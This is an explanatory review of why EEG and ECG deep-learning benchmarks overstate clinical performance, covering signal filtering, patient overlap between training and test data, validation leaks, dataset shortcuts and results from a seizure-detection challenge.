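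Whether to remove an artefact also depends on the intended user. Kessler and colleagues note that designers of brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines through brain signals, may choose to keep predictive artefacts. Muscle activity from a button press could help an interface for someone who can move their hands, but a paralysed user would not produce it.

Even a legitimate artefact can make a score depend on the mix of cases. Suppose a seizure detector relies heavily on muscle activity and finds 95% of convulsive seizures but only 40% of the others. If 70% of the benchmark's seizures are convulsive, its sensitivity is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. On a ward where 30% are convulsive, its sensitivity would be 56.5%. Reporting sensitivity for each seizure type would reveal the problem.

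Researchers can also train a model on the artefact alone, such as the components that ICA would delete. If this model scores nearly as well as the full one, the benchmark does not show that the full model needs brain activity. Whether that matters clinically depends on how specific the artefact is to the disease. Chewing and tooth-brushing also produce muscle activity, so a seizure detector's test set should contain plenty of both.

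Another check is whether a model can distinguish two conditions using only EEG recorded before the event that separates them. Kessler and colleagues found that some of their pipelines made this possible, and they suspect filters that use later samples. Removing artefacts usually made this less likely, even though it also lowered the scores. The equivalent in seizure detection is a model that recognises a seizure in a clip that ends before the seizure begins. That result would also be suspicious, although brain activity may really change beforehand.

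### Filtering ECGs that are already fairly clean

ECG classifiers seem less sensitive to filtering. In *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning*, Salimi, Kalmady and colleagues (2023) trained three models on three collections of twelve-lead ECGs, including PTB-XL. They left the signal unfiltered or limited it to 1–30, 1–50 or 1–100 Hz, and repeated every combination on 20 random divisions of the data. Filtering made no measurable difference overall (p = 0.904), nor for any of the 20 diagnoses after they corrected for the number of tests. Their statistical test did not pair the runs that shared a division of the data, so it could have missed a small effect.

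Changing the scale of the signal mattered more. Salimi and colleagues found that min-max normalisation, which rescales a signal to fit a fixed range, slightly lowered scores overall. The evidence of an effect was strongest for high voltage in the left ventricle and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Doctors recognise both partly from the height of the waves, which this step can erase. The noise filters had no detectable effect on either diagnosis.

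A filtered test set can still hide differences between models. Sehun Kim (2024), in *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead ECG with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, introduced ECG-JEPA, which first learns from unlabelled ECGs by predicting an internal description of hidden stretches of the signal. Kim used about 174,000 recordings for this stage, without removing noise. Kim then kept the model fixed, trained a simple classifier on its output and tested the classifier on PTB-XL with a 0.67–40 Hz filter, without a filter, and with added noise.

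On the filtered recordings, KED, a model trained on ECGs together with text, scored slightly higher than one of the two versions of ECG-JEPA. The gaps between models widened as the noise increased, and KED's AUROC fell more steeply. Kim plots these scores but doesn't list them, so it is hard to judge how much performance drops from leaving out the filter alone. Still, ranking models only on filtered recordings could favour one that handles noise less well.

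"Raw" has a different meaning in an experiment from Joseph Picone's group at Temple University, where it refers to the eight signals that an ECG machine measures. Alexandrov, Dumitrescu and colleagues, in *Channel Efficiency in ECG-Based Multi-label Cardiac Diagnosis*, compared these with the usual twelve leads, four of which the machine calculates by adding and subtracting measured signals. They trained the same network design on Brazilian ECGs and tested it on 827 records that cardiologists had labelled with particular care. They scored it by micro-F1, an F1 score that pools the decisions for all diagnoses.

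| Training records | Test micro-F1, 8 measured leads | Test micro-F1, 12 leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.503 | 0.213 |
| 20,000 | 0.702 | 0.551 |
| 200,000 | 0.842 | 0.796 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.865 | 0.852 |

The eight measured leads scored higher than all twelve at every training size, but the margin shrank as the training data grew. On a separate set of 5,000 records used to monitor training, twelve leads scored slightly higher at three of the four sizes. When the group repeated the eight-lead training on 200,000 records with five different random starting points, the test scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.828, which includes the twelve-lead result. Alexandrov and colleagues write in their abstract that raw signals perform better, but they report in their results that the two versions do not differ statistically. The calculated leads contain no new information and the network can work them out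 itself, so the experiment tests the effect of redundant input, not noise removal. The group leaves a comparison with heavily preprocessed signals to future work.

These ECG experiments mostly used short, standard hospital recordings. Most PTB-XL records had no noted quality problems, and a filter can change little in a record that is already clean. Salimi and colleagues limit their advice to "large, carefully curated datasets". Their result does not show that filtering is unimportant for a chest patch worn by someone who is walking.

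### Cleaning the training data or the test data

In the comparisons of filters and artefact removal, the researchers prepared the training and test recordings the same way. Their results show which pipeline to build, but not how much a cleaned benchmark overstates performance on hospital recordings that haven't been cleaned.

Let *S*(clean, raw) be the score of a model trained on cleaned recordings and tested on raw ones, and name the other combinations in the same way. The benchmark reports *S*(clean, clean). If the hospital does not reproduce the cleaning, the overstatement is *S*(clean, clean) − *S*(clean, raw). Del Pup and colleagues and Salimi and colleagues instead measured *S*(clean, clean) − *S*(raw, raw), which is the sum of two differences:

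[*S*(clean, clean) − *S*(clean, raw)] + [*S*(clean, raw) − *S*(raw, raw)]

The first is the overstatement. The second is the effect of training on cleaned recordings when the test recordings are raw, which is negative if the model never learned to handle noise.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 when its training and test sets are both clean, 0.88 when both are raw, and 0.70 when only the training set is clean. The two matched conditions differ by only 0.02, but a hospital that ran the model trained on clean data on raw signals would see the score fall by 0.20. This hypothetical example shows why finding no effect of filtering in matched comparisons cannot rule out a large loss from a mismatch. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test one trained model on both the clean and raw versions of the same recordings.

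Darankoum, Villalba and colleagues (2024), in *From epilepsy seizures classification to detection*, changed the preparation of the test data more drastically, though they also changed the scoring. They trained networks on EEG from epileptic mice and tested them on 17 animals not used in training. In the first version of the test, they cut the clips at the seizure boundaries that experts had marked, so no clip mixed seizure with ordinary activity. They also normalised each recording using only its seizure-free stretches. Both steps require knowing in advance where the seizures are. In the second version, they moved a window along the continuous signal and normalised each recording using its first five minutes, as a device could.

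The best F1 score fell from 0.868 on the prepared clips to 0.565 on the continuous signal. But the continuous-signal test counted a seizure as found only if the detected start and end were both within one second of the expert's marks. When the window moved two seconds at a time, the best network scored 0.363 and the other three scored zero. Moving it half a second at a time raised the best network's score to 0.565. Much of the fall therefore comes from the strict timing rule, and the experiment does not show how much comes from the prepared clips.

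### When the pipeline is part of the system

If a device filters every recording before passing it to the model, a fair test evaluates the filter and model together, because the clinician never uses the model on unfiltered signal. For a Parkinson's test that ran EEGNet after ICA, the relevant result would be the roughly 67% from networks trained and tested on cleaned signal, not the roughly 50% from networks trained and tested on raw signal. *HeartBeatAI* (2026), a classifier for several ECG diagnoses, uses a simple pipeline of this kind, with a 0.5–45 Hz filter followed by normalisation of each lead. A monitor could run a causal version of this filter continuously.

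This defence holds only if the developers fix the pipeline before they see the test scores. Someone who tried all 2,592 of Kessler and colleagues' variants on the test set and reported the best would be selecting partly on luck. Kessler and colleagues accept a search over pipelines if researchers cross-validate it and then test the winner on independent data.

The pipeline must also run without manual help. Razmara and colleagues describe software that marks an EEG channel as bad if it stays flat for more than five seconds or if its correlation with an estimate from the other channels is below 0.8. They also advise a quick manual check, because strict settings can flag too many channels. If nobody will check the software's choices at the bedside, the test should not include manual corrections.

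Whether a cleaning step counts as automatic depends on the use. Software can run ICA on a complete five-minute recording before assessing it for Parkinson's disease. A seizure alarm cannot wait for the end of the night, so it would have to estimate the components from earlier signal. For real-time use, Razmara and colleagues mention minimum-phase filters, which shift the waves in time but add less delay.

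Finally, the evaluation has to include every recording, even those the pipeline handles badly. The ASR step in Del Pup and colleagues' heaviest pipeline repairs noisy stretches and keeps them in the test. Kessler and colleagues used a tool that can either repair or delete noisy trials, and it probably deleted many when they omitted the steps that level the signal. If a device would delete the same stretches, its developers should report them as unanswered cases.

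A test also has to include the recordings that people would otherwise remove before the pipeline starts. Darankoum and colleagues enrolled a mouse only if its signal was clear enough and its seizures had a distinct beginning and end. Their test on continuous recordings was more realistic than their test on clips, but the detector was still never tested on a mouse with a poor signal.

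## Does the model learn the disease, the patient or the dataset?

Many near-perfect scores in the literature come from cleaned recordings, but cleaning is not the only possible reason a model does worse on a ward. The training data may have included recordings from the test patients, or the model may have learned patterns that reflect how researchers assembled the dataset. Either problem can inflate a score even on unfiltered recordings.

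### How a clip can give away its source

A person's heartbeats and brain rhythms keep much the same shape throughout a recording, so when clips are split at random, almost every test clip closely resembles training clips from the same person. If 80% of the clips go into training, a test clip with a neighbour on each side has at least one of them in the training set 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²).

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how a model can use this. Let *x* be a clip, *y* its label and *z* its source, meaning the person or the unbroken stretch of recording it came from. The probability of a label is a sum over the possible sources:

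P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) · P(*z* | *x*)

If the clip contains no trace of the disease, P(*y* | *x*, *z*) reduces to P(*y* | *z*), which depends only on the source. The model can still answer correctly by identifying the source and giving its label. In many diagnostic datasets, all of a person's clips carry the same label, so the model can confuse two people with the same disease and still be right. This method fails on a new patient, whose label was never in the training data.

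To get recordings without brain activity, Xu and colleagues fitted 64 EEG electrodes to each of ten watermelons and recorded for over an hour. They divided the recordings into blocks and labelled them as if the watermelons had taken part in published experiments on human volunteers. A small network trained on randomly chosen clips identified which of four "emotions" a clip was labelled with 88.7% of the time, and which of two "listening directions" 82.7% of the time. When the researchers kept each block entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, accuracy fell to 24.7% and 50.0%, about what guessing would give. On human EEG with irrelevant emotion labels, the same change reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 25.3%.

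Filtering out slow drift does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the network could reach high accuracy using any single frequency band. In people, the strength of the brain's rhythms also varies over several minutes, and no filter can remove this variation without removing the rhythms.

These were not diagnostic tasks, and the main experiments used a separate network for each watermelon, so the networks were recognising stretches of time, not individuals. The result is therefore relevant to seizure detectors trained for a single patient. If a child's one-minute seizure is cut into twelve clips, a random 80/20 split puts about ten in training and two in the test, so the detector only has to recognise that minute. Testing it on a different seizure avoids this.

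### Two ways to divide the MIT-BIH recordings

Patient overlap between the training and test sets helps a model on MIT-BIH because one patient's abnormal beats tend to look alike, and a model that has trained on some of them can easily find the rest. Recognising the patient is not enough to determine the label, since the same patient can have both normal and abnormal beats.

De Chazal and colleagues proposed a patient-level split in 2004, because the American testing standard does not specify how to divide the data. According to Silva and colleagues, de Chazal's group left out the four recordings with paced beats, separated the odd-numbered recordings from the even-numbered ones, and then swapped some to balance the beat types. This gave 22 recordings with about 51,000 beats for training and 22 with about 50,000 for testing. The split does not fully separate patients, because recordings 201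 and 202 come from the same patient but are in different sets.

Two decades later, most influential ECG studies still do not use different patients for training and testing. Of the 122 papers that Silva and colleagues reviewed, 37 (30.3%) did, using de Chazal's split or another. They chose 100 of the papers by citation count and 22 for their attention to low-power hardware, so the figure does not describe the whole field.

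One network in their review has results for both kinds of split, and two papers from 2026 make similar comparisons. *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard convolutional network, not the system it proposed. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) tested low-power classifiers built from simple logic gates, comparing an earlier version with one that received better input features.

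| Classifier | Measure | Random split | Patient-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in the 122-paper review | Accuracy | 99.5% | 88.3% |
| Same network | Precision | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| Standard convolutional network | Sensitivity to early beats from the upper chambers | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Same network | Sensitivity to fusion beats | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Logic gates, earlier version | Accuracy | 97.5% | 91.1% |
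| Logic gates, better features | Accuracy | 98.4% | 94.3% |

A program that called every beat in the patient-level test set normal would score 89.8%, so the earlier logic-gate classifier beat it by only 1.3 points. The random split also understated the benefit of better features, which raised the score by 0.9 points there and 3.2 points on new patients.

Performance drops so much on early beats from the upper chambers because their QRS complex looks nearly normal. They differ from normal beats mainly in their timing and in the small P wave before the QRS complex. Li and colleagues found that their own, much larger system labelled 64% of these beats as normal in new patients. However, a simple linear classifier in Silva and colleagues' review found 92.5% of them under a patient-level split, though only 39.9% of the beats it flagged were actually of this type.

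The 30.3% may even be an overestimate. The review marks some studies as patient-level although they report accuracies above 99% on MIT-BIH, while the best earlier result that Mommen and colleagues list for de Chazal's split is 94.5%. These studies may have divided the data differently, but readers should check how each one did it.

Training on the test patient is legitimate if the device will also train on its user. For a device that adapts to its wearer, as Kim's heartbeat classifier does, researchers can train on the first few minutes of a recording and test on the rest. A random split scatters training beats over the whole recording, including after the beat being tested. Razmara and colleagues recommend testing within the same person when a system is meant to be personal, and on people left out of training when it is meant to generalise.

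### Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease in four-second clips

In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of how the data are split. They trained more than 100,000 networks, varying the split while keeping the data cleaning fixed for each task. One task was to distinguish 40 people with Parkinson's disease from 41 healthy people, and another was to classify 88 people as having Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither. The third was to tell whether a volunteer was moving the left fist, moving the right fist, or imagining one of those two movements.

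In the Alzheimer's task, each person contributed about 196 clips, so a random ten-way split left roughly 176 clips from each test person in the training set. With this split, three of the four network designs scored almost 100% on both disease tasks. When the researchers kept each person's clips together, the best median balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where guessing gives 33%. The worst network on the Parkinson's task scored 53.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

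The fist task is a natural control. Every volunteer made every movement, so identifying the volunteer did not help predict the movement. Scores on this task were modest under both divisions, and the drop was much smaller.

A lower score on new people could also mean that the patient-level test is too harsh, perhaps because people vary so much that a model cannot learn enough from a few dozen. Del Pup and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison cannot settle this, but their preliminary check with an extra set of held-out people indicated that the random division was too optimistic.

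The network's accuracy was close to 0% for some people it had never seen. Guessing in a two-way task would label about half of a person's clips correctly, so accuracy near zero means the network put nearly all of that person's clips in the wrong group. Del Pup and colleagues suggest that the networks matched each new person to the training subjects they most resembled. Xu and colleagues argue that if a network can sort its training clips by recognising their sources, training does little to make it learn the disease, even if the test is fair. A patient-level split exposes that failure but does not fix it, and a better training method might get more out of the same data.

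### Leaks that remain after patients are separated

Even the 85.4% and 58.1% are probably somewhat high. A network trained for too long starts to memorise its training data, so researchers regularly check it on a validation set and keep the version with the lowest error. In many studies, the validation set is also the test set, so researchers report the version that happened to do best on the test people.

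Del Pup and colleagues measured this leak by leaving out one person at a time. One procedure used the left-out person's data both to decide when to stop training and to score the model. The other, called nested, used a different person's data to decide when to stop. The table gives median balanced accuracy, with the nested values calculated from the percentage changes in their results.

| Network | Parkinson's, same person | Parkinson's, nested | Dementia, same person | Dementia, nested |
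|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowNet | 99.4% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 63.0% |
| EEGNet | 97.8% | 76.7% | 94.4% | 59.9% |
| DeepConvNet | 100% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 52.4% |
| T-ResNet | 91.4% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 45.1% |

Every network was tested on people absent from its training data, so all these scores would count as patient-level results. The leak also changed which network scored best. DeepConvNet led for Parkinson's disease and EEGNet for dementia with the leak, but ShallowNet, the smallest network, led on both once it was removed. The effect is especially large here because the stopping point was tuned to a single person, and it was smaller when groups of people were held out. Nested testing takes a lot of computation, since leaving out every pair among 88 people requires 7,656 training runs per network. For datasets of more than 50 people, Del Pup and colleagues recommend a version with 100 runs.

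Choosing features before dividing the data causes a similar leak. Suppose researchers have recordings from 50 people, half of them patients, and calculate 5,000 features that have nothing to do with the disease. By chance, the strongest will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the diagnosis. If the researchers pick the 20 best features using all 50 people before setting some aside for testing, the test people's data will have influenced the choice. The model will then score well on the test people but no better than chance on new people. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the features again in each round of testing, using only the training people.

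A milder form of this is hard to avoid. Mommen and colleagues report the best result over several network depths, which favours whichever depth happened to suit the test recordings best.

Normalising before the split usually does less damage, because the mean and standard deviation contain no diagnoses. With 100 equally long recordings, each contributes 1% of the pooled mean. Early normalisation matters more when the test recordings come from a different device, since including them can hide part of the difference the test should reveal. Calculating the values from the training set alone, or normalising each recording separately, avoids this. Repeating rare clips to balance the classes is riskier, because if researchers do it before a random split, identical copies can end up in both the training and test sets.

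### When the collection of the data predicts the diagnosis

*Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset*, Williams's paper for the 2026 Computing in Cardiology conference, examines a benchmark for predicting future cognitive impairment from overnight sleep studies. Williams compared ten approaches, including neural networks that took the brain and eye signals directly as input. Another predictor used no information about the patient and ranked each hospital's recordings by date, treating later ones as higher risk.

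Predicting from the date alone gave an age-adjusted AUROC of 0.751 on the benchmark's hidden validation data, compared with 0.752 for the best official entry. The networks that used raw signals scored 0.683 to 0.701 when tested across hospitals, but 0.501 to 0.556 on the hidden data, close to guessing.

The recording date predicted who was a case because a person needed at least 2,192 days of follow-up, about six years, to count as a non-case. If the follow-up records ended in 2020, someone whose sleep was recorded in 2016 could enter the dataset as a case but never as a non-case. Later recordings therefore contained a higher share of cases. When Williams removed the timing differences related to follow-up, the date's AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.527.

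The best entry could have reached its score by using the recording date or by detecting real signs of disease, and the score alone doesn't show which. The difference would be obvious in a clinic, because every new patient has a recent recording date and a model that had learned this rule would classify them all as high risk.

Recording equipment can reveal the diagnosis in a similar way. Suppose a team records its patients at 200 samples per second, takes healthy volunteers from an archive recorded at 500, and resamples everything to 250. The files now have the same format, but the patients' recordings contain nothing between 100 and 125 Hz, while the volunteers' contain at least some noise there. A model can separate the groups perfectly by measuring the power in that band. Using different low-pass filters for the two groups would create the same kind of difference.

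Splitting by patient does not help, because the test patients were recorded on the same equipment as the training patients. Filtering every recording to below 100 Hz would help, and in this case a lower score after cleaning would better reflect how well the model detects disease. The filter would not remove other traces of the equipment, such as the amplifier's noise level or a different mains frequency.

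It is safer to record patients and healthy people with the same equipment. Del Pup and colleagues used Parkinson's recordings from two collections with different sampling rates, channels and reference electrodes. Each collection included both groups, with 15 patients and 16 healthy people in one and 25 of each in the other, so a model that used only the collection to make its prediction could correctly classify at most 41 of the 81 people. In the Bonn EEG dataset, by contrast, the type of electrode completely separates the healthy clips from the seizure clips.

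### Removing part of the signal from a trained model

Researchers often don't know in advance which shortcut to look for. In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) therefore changed one property of the signal at a time and measured how much a trained model's performance dropped. They looked at how the signal's power is spread over frequencies. In EEG, power falls smoothly as frequency rises, and brain rhythms appear as bumps on this curve. The smooth part varies with age, alertness and disease, and also with recording conditions.

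The researchers split each recording into its frequencies, flattened the smooth part of the spectrum, and rebuilt the signal without changing the timing of its waves. They trained the networks only on the original recordings.

| Task | Network | Balanced accuracy, original | Balanced accuracy, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake or asleep (EEG) | EEGNet | 0.939 | 0.502 |
| Normal or abnormal hospital EEG | EEGNet | 0.804 | 0.707 |
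| Imagined left or right fist (EEG) | EEGNet | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Normal or abnormal ECG (PTB-XL) | ResNet1D | 0.860 | 0.512 |

A model may do worse on altered signals simply because they are unfamiliar, so a drop in its score does not by itself prove that it relied on the smooth part. Bindra and Panwar partly address this with controls. Taking the signal apart and rebuilding it unchanged made almost no difference, except in one pretrained network, whose score fell to chance. Flattening also had almost no effect on distinguishing two stages of deeper sleep, so it does not destroy everything useful in an EEG.

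Age was a plausible shortcut, because people with abnormal recordings were older. The researchers compared 921 pairs of people, one with a normal EEG and one with an abnormal EEG, matched for sex and for age to within five years. Flattening still lowered the networks' balanced accuracy by 0.08 to 0.21. It also worsened a simpler model's performance within early recordings, within late recordings, and when the model was trained on one period and tested on the other. Age and recording period therefore do not fully explain the result, and the smooth curve may be a real sign of disease.

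The ECG result is harder to interpret. The neural networks' drop remained around 0.3 after matching for age and sex, but the smooth curve fitted ECGs poorly (median *R*² of 0.273), partly because the sharp QRS complexes spread power over many frequencies. Flattening may therefore have distorted the heartbeats that a cardiologist would read, and such distortion should reduce a network's accuracy.

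### How much of the inflation do these causes explain?

Patient overlap between training and test data is probably the main reason for near-perfect scores in beat classification on MIT-BIH and in diagnosing brain disease from small EEG collections. In Del Pup and colleagues' study, separating the patients while keeping the cleaning fixed lowered even the best network's score by about 15 points on Parkinson's disease and 40 on dementia. Filtering made no measurable difference in the ECG experiments on curated recordings, while separating patients halved the precision of the network in Silva and colleagues' review. The problem is also widespread. Del Pup and colleagues cite a review by Brookshire and colleagues in which only 27% of 63 deep-learning EEG studies clearly avoided it.

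Patient overlap between training and test sets explains less in other cases. The standard split of PTB-XL keeps all of a patient's recordings together, so overlap does not raise the scores of models tested on it. It also doesn't explain the low precision of seizure detectors on full-length recordings, where seizures are rare.

No general figure can be given for the effect of dataset shortcuts, because each shortcut depends on how a particular dataset was collected. In the sleep benchmark, the recording date could account for the entire best score, and it also worked across hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.799. Testing at another hospital therefore does not always expose a shortcut, especially if both hospitals selected their patients by the same rule. PTB-XL has a milder shortcut, age, which splitting the data by patient does not remove. People with abnormal ECGs are on average 13 years older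 than those with normal ones, so a model that only estimated age would still do better than chance on new patients.

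## How do seizure detectors fare on days of continuous hospital EEG?

The best of 28 seizure detection algorithms had an F1 score of 32% on continuous hospital EEG that the developers had never seen. Detectors often classify more than 99% of the short, hand-picked Bonn clips correctly.

Part of the difference comes from the task. *From epilepsy seizure classification to detection* (2026), the journal version of Darankoum and colleagues' mouse study, points out that researchers mostly test whether a model can classify a clip, while doctors need to find seizures in a long recording.

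### Near-perfect scores on the Bonn clips

The Bonn clips are probably the most common test of seizure detectors. A review by Miltiadous and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, collected results from 89 studies that used only these clips and 20 that used only CHB-MIT.

*Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Variational Mode Decomposition and Deep Forest* reports a typical result, 99.31% accuracy in telling seizure clips from others. The method splits each clip into components that cover narrow frequency bands, then classifies the clip with layers of decision trees. The researchers used only clips recorded inside the skull, so the model could not rely on the difference between scalp and implanted electrodes.

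They divided the clips into ten equal parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. All the seizure clips come from five patients, too few for each part to have its own, so clips from the same patient must have appeared in both training and test data. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on new patients, even before considering how carefully the Bonn team chose the clips.

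The same method did slightly worse on the Freiburg dataset, which has longer recordings. It detected 95.2% of the seizure clips with a specificity of 98.56%, which amounts to about 21 minutes of false alarms in a day without seizures. For two patients, it detected fewer than 80% of the seizure clips.

Recordings from inside the skull are also easier to classify. They contain much less noise than scalp recordings, and algorithms trained on them are typically more accurate, according to the systematic review *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography*. The review notes published accuracies of up to 100%, but found that few algorithms had fully addressed its criteria for clinical use, which were performance on new patients, computing requirements, explainability and clinically relevant scores.

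### Whole recordings from new patients

To avoid the usual shortcuts, Ali and colleagues tested their CHB-MIT detector on patients not used for training, kept the natural ratio of seizure to non-seizure clips, and did not filter the signal. They calculated 92 features for each channel of every five-second clip, kept the 32 most useful, and classified the clips with a random forest. They then joined the positive clips into events.

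The detector found 72.6% of seizures when the researchers divided the patients into five groups, and 75.3% when they left out one patient at a time, which provides more training data. The share it found ranged from 0% to 100% across patients. It made about five false detections an hour, or roughly 120 a day.

Even this study left out some seizures. The channels differ between recordings, and the researchers kept only the most common arrangement, which covers 655 of the 686 records and 175 of the 198 seizures. If the detector had missed all 23 excluded seizures, its 75.3% detection rate would fall to about 67%, and if it had found them all, the rate would rise to about 78%. The researchers excluded recordings because of their electrode arrangement, not because of how clear the seizures were, so the true rate is probably close to the reported one.

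A very different detector performed similarly on the same children. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, trained EEGNet on recordings from 569 people at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and tested it on CHB-MIT. EEGNet detected 76% of seizures but raised 74 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 21 was for an actual seizure.

*Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* checked whether published scores hold up under shared evaluation rules. It identified 19 relevant papers on detectors meant for new patients and re-implemented three of the algorithms. All three had a sensitivity above 90%, but their precision was only 10 to 40%, or 1.5 to 9 false alarms for every correct one. The results differed considerably from the published ones and varied between datasets, possibly because seizures are more frequent in some datasets than in others.

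### How SzCORE counts seizures

SzCORE (Seizure Community Open-source Research Evaluation) is a set of common rules for testing seizure detectors. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, sets out the rules in *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*. The main score counts seizures, but there is also a second-by-second score for machine-learning researchers.

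The software first merges events less than 90 seconds apart, separately for the experts' marks and the detector's alarms, then splits events longer than five minutes. Next it extends each expert-marked seizure by 30 seconds at the start and 60 seconds at the end. A seizure counts as found if any alarm overlaps this extended period. An alarm that overlaps no extended seizure counts as false.

EPFL allows the tolerances because neurologists disagree slightly about when a seizure starts and ends, seizures rarely follow each other within seconds, and a slightly early or long alarm does little harm in many uses. The 90 seconds in the merging rule is the sum of the two tolerances.

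These rules allow large timing errors. For a one-minute seizure that starts at 10:00, any alarm between 9:59:30 and 10:02 counts as a detection, so a one-second alarm 50 seconds after the seizure ends gets full credit. That would be acceptable for software that helps a doctor review yesterday's recording, but useless for calling a nurse. Darankoum and colleagues allowed an error of one second, so their F1 scores can't be compared with SzCORE scores.

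Any-overlap scoring also has a loophole. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), which concerns seizure detection in newborns, notes that a detector could raise one continuous alarm and find every seizure with only one false detection counted against it. SzCORE's five-minute limit mostly closes this loophole by splitting a day-long alarm into 288 events, nearly all of them false.

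SzCORE leaves out specificity and accuracy, partly because both are close to 100% for almost any detector when seizures are rare. It is also unclear what would count as one "non-seizure event".

### Twenty-eight algorithms on a hidden dataset

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* describes an open challenge in which Jonathan Dan and colleagues at EPFL used these rules. The challenge was linked to a conference in March 2025. Nineteen teams submitted 30 trained algorithms as sealed software packages, and 28 ran successfully. The teams could train on any data but never had access to the test recordings.

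The test set contained 4,360 hours of scalp EEG from 65 patients at the Filadelfia Danish Epilepsy Centre in Dianalund, recorded between 2018 and 2020. The patients were 5 to 66 years old, with a median age of 34, and the organisers used 18 to 98 hours from each. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 398 seizures, or about one every 11 hours.

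The organisers converted all recordings to the same format, with 19 channels, an average reference and 256 samples per second. A bedside device could do the same conversion, and the submitted algorithms did any filtering themselves. The dataset is therefore much closer to the intended use than a collection of clips.

The organisers calculated sensitivity and precision for each patient, then averaged them over the 65 patients. The table shows seven of the 28 results.

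| Algorithm | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 37% | 29% | 32% | 1 |
| Van Gogh Detect | 39% | 25% | 30% | 3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 30% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 15% | 24% | 13 |
| EventNet | 60% | 8% | 14% | 20 |
| Random Forest | 5% | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 2% | 290 |

The winner, SeizureTransformer, is a neural network that processes a minute of EEG at a time and estimates the probability of a seizure at every sample. It missed nearly two-thirds of the seizures. STORM's result is close to that of an alarm left on almost all the time, since a continuous alarm produces 288 events a day.

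The ranking of the algorithms depends on how their scores are combined. When the organisers ranked the algorithms separately for each patient and averaged the ranks, HySEIZa v1 came first and SeizureTransformer ninth, but the difference was not statistically significant. SeizureTransformer did very well for some patients and detected no seizures in others. The five algorithms with the highest F1 scores all missed every seizure in 15 of the 65 patients. Ali and colleagues found similarly uneven performance among children in Boston.

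Short seizures were harder to detect. Seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms detected had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three-quarters detected. Only one seizure was missed by all 28 algorithms.

The detectors also varied widely in how much computing they used. SeizureTransformer processed the whole dataset with about one hour of graphics-processor time and 128 hours of ordinary processor time. STORM used almost 49,000 processor hours, or about 11 for each hour of EEG. A hospital would struggle to supply that much computing while monitoring many patients at once.

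### Why the winning score fell from 43% to 32%

In the 2025 version of their paper, the organisers reported an F1 score of 43% and a precision of 45% for the winner. In the 2026 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they reported 32% and 29%. Sensitivity is 37% in both, so the detector's output probably stayed the same and the calculation changed.

The likely reason is how the organisers scored patients for whom the detector raised no alarm. Precision for these patients is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The 2026 version counts it as zero, a rule that the 2025 version does not state. If the earlier average left these patients out, there must have been about 23 of them, because an average precision of 45% over 42 patients falls to 29% over all 65 when the other 23 count as zero. SeizureTransformer would then have raised no alarm for about a third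 of the patients, all of whom had at least one seizure.

The organisers probably also changed how they averaged the F1 score. The 32% is about what the F1 formula gives for the average sensitivity (37%) and average precision (29%). The same formula gives 41% for the older averages of 37% and 45%, not the reported 43%.

The newer figure is the better measure of how well the detector would work on a ward, where missing a seizure is a failure. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on EEG tasks, similarly gives an F1 score of zero to a model that detects no seizures. If the explanation is right, the older precision is still informative, because it shows how far doctors could trust the alarms in patients for whom the detector raised any.

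### What the developers had reported

Almost every algorithm did worse in the challenge than its developers had reported. The developers had tested on data they chose themselves, often a held-out part of the training set.

| Algorithm | F1 score reported by its developers | F1 score in the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% |
| STORM | 76% | 2% |
| Gradient Boost, three versions | 72% | 3–7% |
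| HySEIZa, two versions | 66% | 14–24% |
| S4Seizure, three versions | 62–70% | 22–27% |
| EventNet | 22–52% | 14% |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51% | 19% |
| EEGWaveNet | 2–31% | 2% |

Developers who reported a wide range of scores, presumably because they had tested on several datasets, came closest to their challenge scores. The challenge scores of zhu-transformer and EEGWaveNet fall within the reported range. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because not all developers used SzCORE's rules, but the overestimates are probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

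The training data probably mattered as well. Fifteen of the 20 distinct approaches had trained on the Temple University Hospital seizure collection (TUSZ), which includes patients in intensive care as well as on epilepsy wards. The other five scored 6% or less, and three of these had trained only on the children in CHB-MIT. But several of the weakest entries had used TUSZ, including SD2025 and STORM, which had also trained on Temple's much larger general EEG archive.

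### Commercial detectors and later results

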